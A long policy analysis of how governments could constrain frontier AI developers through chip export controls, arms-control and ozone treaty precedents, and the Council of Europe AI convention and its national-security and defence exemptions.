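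Earlier controls have had mixed results. DeepSeek said that it trained the model that made it famous in January 2025 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the first American limits. The American government took about a year to restrict the H800s, and Chinese companies stockpiled them in the meantime. Jimmy Goodrich of the RAND Corporation argues in Swanson and Tobin's *Did US tech control failure spur China’s AI leap?* that a faster ban would have made DeepSeek's work harder. On this view, DeepSeek's success shows only that the controls came too late. But CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that American officials also underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

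### Smuggling and Chinese chips

Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that banned chips worth $1 billion entered China in roughly three months from April 2025. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, that would be 25,000 chips, more than 30 times the new rental threshold. Smugglers probably charge more, so the true number may be lower. The estimate is also well over a year old. Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad fairly easily then, and smuggling may be more profitable now that renting is harder.

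The evidence for other smuggling claims is weaker. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, said in early 2025 that DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 H100s, but Swanson and Tobin found no evidence that DeepSeek had used smuggled chips. Nvidia and the American government maintained at the time that smuggling was limited. More recently, Nvidia's newer B300 chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

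China can also make its own chips, though not enough of them. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese foundry SMIC, a more advanced chip than the controls were supposed to allow. By mid-2025 Huawei's AI chips matched Nvidia's best in some respects, but Huawei made far fewer chips than Nvidia. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says Chinese chipmakers still struggle to supply enough computing power to train AI models. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to Huawei's chips, while Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can work reliably throughout a long training run.

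### A slower developer has no new duties

If Moonshot releases Kimi K4 in July instead of January, no export rule requires it to use the extra six months to test whether the model can help someone make a weapon. The rules also don't require it to report incidents or protect the model's weights from theft. Moonshot might even test less, because testing takes computing power that it could use for training.

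American licensing rules barely distinguish between careful and careless developers because they depend on where a company or its parent has its headquarters. A Chinese company with an excellent safety programme would need the same licence as one with none. The November rule requires checks on who owns a customer, but not on what a model can do.

Licences to sell chips directly to China have other conditions. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, as JD Supra reports. The rule that followed, in the Federal Register (2026), limits shipments to half the amount sold for use in the United States and protects American customers' supply. It requires the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and it excludes military users. A buyer could meet all these conditions and still train a dangerous model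 without testing it.

Delay still has some value for safety if companies and governments use the time. Software companies have longer to fix flaws before a more capable hacking model becomes available for download, and governments have longer to pass laws.

### Offering chips on safety conditions

Governments that control the supply of chips could also offer them as an incentive. A developer that would never sign a pledge might agree to test its models in return for 20,000 chips. In the earlier model of why companies sign pledges, this would greatly increase R, the benefit of signing.

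The closest precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. It would have given most countries an allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), a country could have received up to twice as much if its government made satisfactory security commitments. Data centre operators could also have won approval to build abroad if they accepted conditions and reported to BIS. These conditions were mainly meant to keep chips and model weights from reaching unauthorised users. The offer excluded China. The November rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

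A safety version for a Chinese developer might work like this:

1. The developer asks to rent 5,000 chips from a data centre in Malaysia, and the operator applies to BIS for a licence.
2. BIS grants it on condition that the developer has an independent laboratory test each new model for dangerous abilities, reports serious incidents and secures its weights.
3. The operator confirms at intervals that the developer has sent in its test results.
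4. If the results stop coming, the operator cuts off the chips.

Such conditions would work much better for rented chips than for sold ones, because an operator can switch off a rented cluster the same day a customer breaks them, while chips already in Beijing will keep working even if their owner does.

A developer will accept conditions on access to American chips only if it expects the access to be worth more than the burden of complying. Suppose access is worth 100 to a developer, the burden is 30, and the developer sees a 50% chance that Washington will cut it off even if it complies. The expected value of access is 50, more than the burden of 30, so the developer accepts. If Huawei's chips improve until American ones are worth only half as much, the expected value falls to 25 and the developer refuses. Under complete denial, the developer can't obtain the chips whatever it does, so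 it has nothing to lose by refusing to cooperate.

This is the main objection to denial, and its second part is that denial speeds up the search for substitutes. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term but thinks the shift to domestic chips could leave China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Mint suggests that chip scarcity also helps explain why Chinese developers publish their weights, since a company without enough chips to serve its customers can let foreign hosts serve them. If so, the controls encourage open-weight release, which is the hardest kind to undo.

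Supporters of denial can reasonably reply that China was trying to replace American chips long before November 2026 and would probably continue even if the United States sold it everything it wanted. Rhodium Group described the 2023 controls as a bet that time and innovation favoured the United States, and that bet can succeed even if the controls do not stop substitution altogether. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also warns that H200 sales would help China develop better frontier models. If the safety conditions turned out to be unenforceable, the United States would have made a potentially dangerous developer more capable in exchange for commitments it could not enforce.

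Checking compliance is the hardest part of the proposal. A Chinese developer could test the model it trained in Malaysia and say nothing about another that it trained on Huawei chips at home. The Chinese government might also forbid companies to share their test results with foreigners. Conditions on chip access therefore look more promising for developers in countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, which need American chips and have few alternatives, than for those in China. A trial with Chinese developers could start with rented chips, in amounts small enough that a broken promise would do little harm.

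### What supply controls mean for the four test developers

The laboratory in Texas buys its chips in the United States, so export controls don't restrict its supply, however careless the laboratory is. The Fable 5 suspension applied export law to an American company's customers, not to its chips. The laboratory outside Paris can also buy American chips, but its supplier may need a licence if the laboratory uses a large rented cluster to train a model for a Chinese company.

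The Singapore firm must now buy any advanced chips from a licensed supplier. It can still rent them from an American company's data centre in Singapore, unless its parent company is Chinese. Whether it obeys the EU AI Act when it sells to the insurer in Munich does not affect its access to chips.

The current rules pose little threat to the institute in Seoul because they don't restrict South Korean buyers in the same way. If the United States did cut off its access to chips or cloud computing, the institute's next model might come later or be smaller, but its existing models would remain available.

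Sovereign immunity doesn't protect a state developer, such as a military laboratory, from supply controls, because the order goes to the supplier and nobody has to take the laboratory to court. But the laboratory may have stockpiled chips, bought smuggled ones or borrowed computing power from a civilian company. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes how deeply China has tied its commercial AI industry to its military, which makes it hard to deny chips to one without denying them to the other. The controls will also have little effect on a laboratory whose government can make good chips of its own or is a close American ally.

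## Nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties and the states outside them

The American chip controls rest on one country's law, but groups of states have used treaties to put similar pressure on outsiders for decades. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer can't bind a state that refuses to join, so their parties have limited what outsiders can buy, paid poorer states to take part and, in Syria's case, threatened air strikes. Every country eventually joined the ozone treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea says it has left.

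### Limiting what nuclear outsiders can buy

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, lets five parties (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep nuclear weapons, while the rest promise never to acquire them and accept international inspections. About 190 states belong. India and Pakistan first demonstrated working weapons after the treaty took effect (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Israel has never confirmed having nuclear weapons but is commonly believed to have had them since before the treaty existed. None of the three had joined the NPT, so building a bomb did not violate it.

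The treaty does govern its parties' trade with such states. Under Article III, a party may sell nuclear material or equipment to a country outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states only if inspectors can check that the goods stay in peaceful use, whether or not the buyer has joined the treaty. But the rule covers only what the party sells, so a state outside the treaty could buy one reactor under inspection and build another itself without inspection.

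India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common export rules. In 1992 its members closed the gap in Article III by deciding that they would normally sell reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under inspection. To qualify, India, Pakistan and Israel would have had to open their weapons programmes to inspectors, which they were unwilling to do.

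The group's rules are guidelines, not treaty obligations, and each government enforces them through its own export law, much as the United States does with chips. The rules made it harder for the states outside the treaty to get nuclear supplies, and by the mid-2000s India was short of uranium for its power stations. But they did not stop any of the three from building weapons. Pakistan's programme relied on centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from a European enrichment company in the 1970s, and on parts that its agents bought from private firms in several countries. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

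### The 2008 exemption for India

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export rule at the request of the United States, which wanted closer relations with India. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and keep to its moratorium on nuclear tests. It kept its weapons and has still not joined the NPT, but it can now buy foreign uranium and reactors.

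Supporters of the exemption could point out that inspectors gained access to reactors they had never seen, and that decades of refusing to sell to India had not disarmed it. The objection is that India kept its nuclear weapons and still received much of what the NPT offers countries that give them up. South Africa, by contrast, had dismantled six bombs before it joined in 1991. Imported fuel also lets India save its own uranium for weapons if it chooses.

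Pakistan wanted the same treatment but did not get it. China built reactors there anyway, arguing that it had agreed to do so before it joined the suppliers' group in 2004. Restrictions on sales last only as long as suppliers want to keep them, and a government that controls AI chips could likewise make an exception for a country it wanted as an ally.

### North Korea's withdrawal

A state can also become an outsider by withdrawing from a treaty. Article X of the NPT lets a party leave on three months' notice if the party itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea joined in 1985, gave notice in March 1993, and suspended that notice a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of the original notice remained.

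Many parties don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Finke, and the United States still treats the country as violating the treaty. This disagreement has had little practical effect, because the sanctions the UN Security Council imposed after North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006 apply whether or not it is still a party.

No other state has used Article X. An exit clause lets parties escape their obligations, but states may be less willing to join a treaty without one. Finke would include one in an AI treaty only if some capable state remained outside, because the parties might need to respond if that state caught up.

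### Chemical weapons and trade by list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every party, with no privileged group. 193 states have joined. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea have done neither. Egypt says it has stayed out because Israel has not joined the NPT.

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with different rules on trade with non-parties.

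| List | Example | Civilian use | Sales to non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Banned since April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics and pesticides | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies the use |

The restrictions are strictest where they disrupt ordinary industry least. For a Schedule 3 sale, the importing government has to name the end users and promise that the chemical will not be used in weapons or passed on to anyone else. The exporter has to trust a state that has declined to ban those weapons, but the alternative would be to cut off chemicals that factories use in enormous quantities.

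The Schedule 2 ban had some effect even on the United States. American chemical companies supported ratification partly because they would have lost trade with the parties if their country had stayed out, and the United States ratified four days before the Convention took effect. The ban puts much less pressure on Egypt and North Korea, which have smaller chemical industries and security reasons for staying out.

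### Syria's accession in 2013

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes. Within a month, the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria had applied to join the Convention. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained by an unlawful threat of force, but Syria never claimed that this had happened, and the Security Council endorsed the plan.

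Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. Removing them during a civil war was impressive, but the declaration was incomplete. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors compliance, found traces of nerve agents where Syria had declared none, and Syria amended its declaration many times. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

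The other parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After President Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected with the chemical weapons programme, far more than Assad had declared. The threat of force had led to Syria's signature and the destruction of a large stockpile, but not to an honest account of what remained. Inspectors got closer to one only years later, after the government changed.

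### Binding every state through the Security Council

A binding resolution of the UN Security Council is the closest thing to a law for states that haven't agreed to it. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. States give this consent when they join the UN, so the Council doesn't need it again for each new duty.

The Council used this power in Resolution 1540 of April 2004, a few months after Khan's network came to light. The resolution requires every state to:

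- give no support to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups and smugglers, that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- pass and enforce laws against making, acquiring or using these weapons
- secure related materials and control their export

India, Pakistan and Israel have these duties even though they never joined the NPT. Pakistan, then a temporary member of the Council, was uneasy about fifteen governments legislating for the world but voted in favour.

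The resolution requires less of governments than the treaties do. It defines a non-state actor as someone who is not acting under a state's lawful authority, so it does not cover a government's own weapons laboratory. Each state also decides what laws are "appropriate", and the resolution sets no penalty for a state that does little. Nearly all UN members have reported to the committee that follows their progress, but many still have gaps in their laws.

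The veto is the larger limit. A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the same five countries that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons) can block it. All five could accept Resolution 1540 because it did not restrict their own arsenals. But in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria over its use of chemical weapons, and that November Russia vetoed an extension of the investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun.

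A Council resolution on AI would face the same problem, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Both governments might support a duty to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, but either could veto a limit on training that slowed its own companies.

States without a permanent seat on the UN Security Council may also resent the method. When Britain had the Council debate climate change, many countries outside it were angry because they wanted the issue to stay in the General Assembly, where every country has a vote (Barrett, 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). The debate ended without a resolution.

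### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol began with 24 countries in 1987. It required them to cut and later end their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which were then common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. If only some countries had done this, factories could have moved to the others and exported from there.

Article 4 was meant to prevent that. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* gives the current text, which restricts trade with non-parties in stages:

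1. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs and related chemicals from non-parties.
2. From 1993, they also had to ban exports of these chemicals to non-parties.
3. They had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those from non-parties too.
4. They had to consider banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. Experts decided that this was impracticable, according to Barrett, and the parties never did it.

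The parties also had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals and stop subsidising the sale of such factories to outsiders.

Article 4 treats a state according to what it does as well as what it has signed. A non-party can trade freely if the parties find that it fully complies with the limits and it supplies the data to prove it. A state that joined the original treaty but rejected a later amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals in that amendment, so it can't accept only the easier limits and keep exporting the other chemicals.

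### Paying poorer countries to join

The trade ban threatened poorer countries with losses but did not help them pay to replace their equipment. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries cover developing countries' compliance costs. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for this kind of help. Developing countries also got more time to meet the same final requirements as everyone else.

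Membership of the Montreal Protocol became universal in 2009, and the treaty now has 198 parties, including the EU. It has ended the use of more than 99% of the substances it controls, and the ozone layer is recovering.

Barrett argues that the trade ban was the main incentive to join, even though the parties never had to impose it. The threat was credible because the ban would have helped the parties by stopping factories from moving abroad. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) provides some statistical support for this view. It used the dates on which countries ratified to estimate how they influenced one another. According to a summary of its results in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2019), countries that joined early caused others to join because of the trade restriction.

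The effects of the ban and the fund are still hard to separate because both began to matter at about the same time. Ozone depletion was also unusually well suited to a treaty. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists the advantages: a danger that was easy to explain (skin cancer), strong scientific agreement, available substitutes, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. As Barrett notes, the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to sell the replacements, so they gained a new market when the treaty closed the old one.

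Universal membership has not ended disputes over money or compliance. In 2016 the Kigali Amendment extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of greenhouse gases. Emissions of one HFC, HFC-23, remain well above what countries report, according to *An urgent need to reduce emissions* by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The treaty's technical panel had estimated that developing countries would need at least $1.23 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The parties also failed to agree on whether the treaty's secretariat should prepare detailed reports on illegal trade, including online sales.

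### Why a trade ban needs a critical mass

A trade ban on countries outside a treaty also hurts the members that impose it. If only a few countries have joined, a new member gives up trade with most of the world to keep trading with those few. Barrett and Dannenberg model this choice.

Suppose ten identical states are considering a treaty. A state loses 2 units by joining, after counting what it gains from its own restraint. (It gains from other states' restraint whether or not it joins.) Parties and non-parties refuse to trade with each other, and each broken trade link loses both sides 0.5 units.

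If k of the other nine states are already in, a state that joins pays 2 and loses trade with the 9 − k outsiders. If it stays out, it loses trade with the k parties. Its gain from joining is therefore:

0.5k − 0.5(9 − k) − 2 = k − 6.5

Since k is a whole number, joining pays only if at least seven others are in.

| Other states already in (k) | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out | Gain from joining |
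|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 0 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Treaty membership is stable when no state has joined, because none wants to go first, and when every state has joined, because none wants to leave. States might therefore never all join, even if all would be better off in the treaty.

In this model the critical mass is always more than half of the other states, so joining is the riskier choice for a government that has no idea what the others will do. With the numbers above, the critical value of k is 4.5 plus the cost of joining. If a fund from rich countries covered half the cost, reducing it to 1, the critical value would fall from 6.5 to 5.5 and six others would be enough. If joining instead cost 5, the critical value would be 9.5, but there are only nine other states, so a trade ban of this size would not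 persuade any state to join.

India, Pakistan and Israel, which stayed outside the NPT, resemble that last case. Each believed its security depended on having a bomb, and no plausible loss of reactor trade would have outweighed that.

A treaty can reduce the risk of ratifying first by taking effect only after enough states have ratified it. With a minimum of eight in the example, the first seven states to ratify would have no obligations until an eighth ratified. With seven other parties, each would then have no reason to leave, and the remaining two states would gain by joining. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the substances it controlled.

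Barrett and Dannenberg tested this idea with students in Germany, who played for money in groups of five. Each group could either keep trade separate from a shared public good or link the two, so that players who contributed to the good could cut off trade with those who did not. In the harder version, contributing paid off for a player only if all four others contributed too. When any one player could impose the link, all 20 groups tried it, but fewer than half coordinated. When the link took effect only after four of the five players had committed to it, three-quarters of the groups tried it and coordinated.

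Unlike the students in the experiment, governments don't have a table of exact payoffs, and they can retaliate in ways the experiment left out. Barrett warns that a severe sanction is often less credible than a mild one, and that blunt trade restrictions in support of a treaty that others consider unfair could start a trade war. Such restrictions could also break world trade rules. Barrett and Dannenberg describe the World Trade Organization's position as ambiguous, although its past rulings suggest it would view a restriction agreed on by many countries more favourably than one imposed by a single country.

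### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI is most like these cases in depending on advanced chips, which only a few places have the technology to supply. A treaty that included those places would have more leverage over states outside it than the Montreal Protocol did, because CFCs are fairly simple to make.

This concentration also changes the critical mass. Suppose three of the ten states control all the advanced chips, and any other state loses 3 if it is cut off from them. Once those three have joined, each of the other seven avoids that loss by joining and gives up 2, even if none of the others has joined. The critical mass is then those three states instead of any seven. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on this kind of leverage and would deny AI chips to non-parties.

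The three suppliers still have to agree among themselves and keep to the agreement. The 2008 exemption for India shows how the most powerful supplier can persuade the others to relax a rule. The American decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a fee suggests that chip exporters could also be tempted to relax their rules. The suppliers' leverage also shrinks as China's own chips improve.

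### Where it fails

A country cut off from AI models keeps the copies it has already downloaded and can make more at almost no cost, whereas a country cut off from CFCs runs out of them. Nuclear know-how can also spread, as it did to Khan's customers, but a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes a large industrial effort. Training an advanced AI model takes a comparable effort, but running one that somebody else has trained takes far fewer chips.

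The Chemical Weapons Convention can ban trade in sarin because hardly anyone needs it. AI chips are more like the chemicals in Schedule 3, which have too many ordinary uses to ban. The same chips can forecast the weather, run a hospital's software or train a model that designs weapons. An export ban therefore blocks a great deal of harmless trade, while a certificate from the buyer's government would give about as much assurance as it does for phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical.

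**Verification.** Anyone with the right instruments can detect CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and measurements in South Korea and Japan later showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. Emissions then fell. No similar measurement would show what a data centre is computing. Satellite images may show the building and its power supply, but a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one from outside. Inspectors can count chips, but they could miss some if a state's declaration is incomplete, as Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was.

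North Korea took more than three years to go from announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to its first nuclear test. A state outside an AI treaty might need much less time if it had the chips. Finke reports that one developer finished a frontier data centre in about four months and that the fastest plans for the largest ones take a year.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research (2025)*, a survey of the literature, reports the objection that governments are far from agreeing on the risks of AI, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 produced a unified response. It also reports the objection that private companies play a much larger part in AI than in nuclear technology. AI companies also have no equivalent of a CFC substitute. A company that gave up its most advanced models could sell weaker ones, but its customers would notice the difference, so companies would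 probably lose more under an AI treaty than they did under the ozone treaty.

### What treaties like these would mean for the four test developers

A group of states could adopt a treaty that limits dangerous AI training and copies the best provisions of the nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would require each party to criminalize violations by anyone on its territory and by its own citizens anywhere.

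If France and the United States joined the treaty and passed the necessary laws, the laboratories outside Paris and in Texas would have to comply even if they had turned down pledges. If Singapore joined, its courts could fine the Singapore firm, which would solve the EU's problem of collecting fines. If Singapore did not join, the parties could stop chip sales to the firm and forbid customers such as the insurer in Munich to buy its service.

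If South Korea had joined the treaty, it could prosecute the researchers in Seoul, but the treaty could not undo the release of any weights they had already posted. If South Korea stayed out, the parties would lose control over the institute and one of their main suppliers of memory chips.

A military laboratory in a state outside the treaty would have no duties under it. A resolution modelled on Security Council Resolution 1540 would not cover the laboratory either, because the laboratory acts under its government's authority. A chip ban might slow its work. Its government might also join the treaty under pressure, as Syria's did with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and leave the laboratory out of its declaration.

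## The Council of Europe convention and government developers

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation whose 46 member states include all 27 EU countries, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) calls it the only binding international treaty on AI. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports a newer agreement from July 2026, but a treaty that founds an organisation need not put any duties on developers. The convention has little in common with the ozone or chemical weapons treaties, since it has no inspectors or trade limits. It also leaves out national defence, so it does least about governments that develop AI, which other rules also struggle to reach.

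### Who has signed and who is allowed to

By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China, Russia, India or South Korea. Only the EU had ratified it, which it did on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

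The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU has ratified it but is not a member, so the convention needs at least four more ratifications, including three from members. If it received these in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

Many countries outside the convention, including China, Singapore and South Korea, cannot join it yet, so their absence is not a refusal. A country that is not a member of the Council of Europe and took no part in the drafting must wait until the convention is in force, and then for an invitation that every party must approve. Eleven non-members took part in the drafting, but Schwab and colleagues note that none came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia.

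### What the parties promise

The duties fall on governments. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), each party must have measures to:

- keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, and protect democratic institutions
- let people complain about AI systems that violate their rights, with enough information to contest a decision
- identify and reduce risks and, where appropriate, test systems before their first use

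Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses of AI. It must set up independent oversight, and it must report to the other parties within two years of joining.

Governments have a lot of freedom in how they do this. Most articles require them to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a party can rely on laws it already has. According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, guidance and other non-binding measures can count too. Parties settle disputes by negotiation, with no court to rule against them and no fines. A party can leave on little more than three months' notice.

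Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that early drafts included rules that applied directly to companies and specific rights for individuals, such as human review of a decision. Negotiators had removed both by the July 2023 draft. A feasibility study had favoured a looser treaty because detailed rules might be premature or obstruct innovation, and because more states would accept general ones. Stoyanova argues that general duties are not necessarily weaker, since courts can read them together with human rights law.

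### The choice over private companies

Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. It must declare its choice but may change it at any time. Norway has chosen the principles, Ukraine other measures, and the EU has declared that it will apply the principles through the AI Act.

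The explanatory report allows those other measures to be voluntary, so even under a binding treaty, a company could face only a pledge it is free to decline. If the United States ratified the convention, it might cite the White House Accord as one of its measures, but it would struggle to argue that the Accord addresses the risks from a Texas laboratory that refused to sign it. The laboratory outside Paris gains no new duties either, because the AI Act already covers it.

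Schwab and colleagues examined AI rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026. Eight of the twenty had negotiated or signed the convention, and they found that none had gained a duty aimed at general-purpose models by doing so. The convention covers AI systems in general, so its duties apply to chatbots, but it doesn't mention loss of control or help with making biological or nuclear weapons. A government could meet those duties with rules on welfare decisions and job applications, without requiring developers to test whether their models can hack a power station.

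National law fills little of this gap. Only 22% of the provisions in the study are legally binding, and only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide laws that require developers to assess their models' risks.

### Comparing the exemptions

Governments have exempted much of their own work from both the convention and the AI Act. An EU decision on the convention, reproduced by EU Monitor, presents the two national security exemptions together, though they are worded differently.

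| | Convention, Article 3 | AI Act, Article 2(3) |
|---|---|---|
| National security | A party need not apply it to activities "related to" protecting its security | Excludes AI systems used "exclusively" for this purpose |
| Defence | Entirely outside | Excludes AI systems used "exclusively" for this purpose |
| Companies working for the state | Can benefit | Can benefit |
| Conditions | Security work must respect international law and democratic institutions; none for defence | None |

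The Act's exemption is narrower than the convention's because it covers only systems that are exclusively for national security. If a company sells the same face-recognition system to an intelligence agency and an airport, the system does not qualify, and the company has to meet the Act's ordinary rules. The convention's exemption applies by activity, so it can cover the agency's use but not the airport's.

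The Act's exemption also refers only to "AI systems", as the copy in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* shows, whereas the Act's opening paragraph covers both systems and general-purpose models. On a literal reading, a company that sold a general-purpose model only to EU armies would still have a model provider's duties. I doubt the Commission would insist on them, because the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, which includes the new dates, still describes the exemption in the same terms.

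### American states and federal laboratories

American states have less choice about exempting the federal government. Under the US Constitution, a state can't regulate a federal laboratory directly unless Congress allows it, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 1988 that this protection can cover a federal site run by a private contractor. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a contractor-run federal site in California, designs nuclear weapons. If it trained a frontier model, the state probably couldn't make it publish a safety framework.

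A company that trains a model for the Pentagon on its own premises is less protected from state law. States may apply their general laws to federal contractors if they don't single them out. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a Washington state law that made compensation easier to claim, but only for people who worked for federal contractors at a nuclear site. SB 53 applies to developers generally, so a contractor above its compute threshold has the usual duties unless they conflict with federal law. But SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity, so the contractor's safety framework need not cover it.

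People harmed by a military model may also find it hard to sue its maker. Another 1988 ruling gave suppliers of military equipment a defence against state-law claims of faulty design. The defence applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

### Three examples

| Developer | EU AI Act | Convention, once in force | SB 53 |
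|---|---|---|---|
| Military laboratory that trains a model for itself | No duties | Outside | Can't be enforced against a federal laboratory |
| Company that adapts its public model for an army | Duties for the public model, none for a system only the army uses | Covers the public version only | Usual duties, but not for lawful federal uses |
| State-funded company that sells to the public | Usual duties | Covers its public sales | Usual duties |

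Suppose a French military laboratory trains a model to plan cyberattacks. The AI Act doesn't require the laboratory to test the model, protect its weights, or tell the Commission if somebody steals them. France may have its own secret rules for such work. Schwab and colleagues left defence out of their study partly because governments often don't publish such rules, so researchers can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. The Act would apply if the laboratory passed its system to the police for ordinary investigations.

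A company that sells a chatbot to the public and a modified version to an air force still has to test and secure the public model under the EU AI Act. The air force benefits from that work, but the modification might remove the model's refusals, and the Act doesn't require anyone to test the modified version. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) predicts that suppliers with both kinds of customer will build separate versions. It adds that EU data protection law may still apply if the system uses personal data that private companies collected, because the EU's Court of Justice has limited that law's security exemption to purely governmental activity.

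Military work can also expose a company to attack. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that civilian objects become lawful targets when they make an effective contribution to military action. A data centre that runs an army's targeting software might be a lawful target, even if most of its customers are shops and hospitals.

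State funding makes little difference to a company's legal position. Both exemptions depend on an activity's purpose, so a company that a ministry owns outright has the same duties as a private one when it sells a chatbot in Germany. It also can't usually rely on sovereign immunity, because courts in most countries don't extend it to commercial activity. An EU regulator could therefore fine the company, and could collect the fine if the company had assets in Europe.

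### The argument over the exemptions

*Recital 24* of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the defence exemption partly on the ground that international law already governs military activity. Governments also have practical reasons to exempt defence. An army that publishes its model's weaknesses helps its enemies. A state that accepts limits its rivals reject may fall behind them, a problem the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called a "prisoner's dilemma" in The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*.

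Critics reply that governments can do the most harm with AI. Campaigners cited by Verfassungsblog fear that authorities will interpret "national security", which has no common definition across the EU, broadly enough to cover matters such as border control. According to the article, the convention's exemption is also hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe's central treaty, does not exclude national security.

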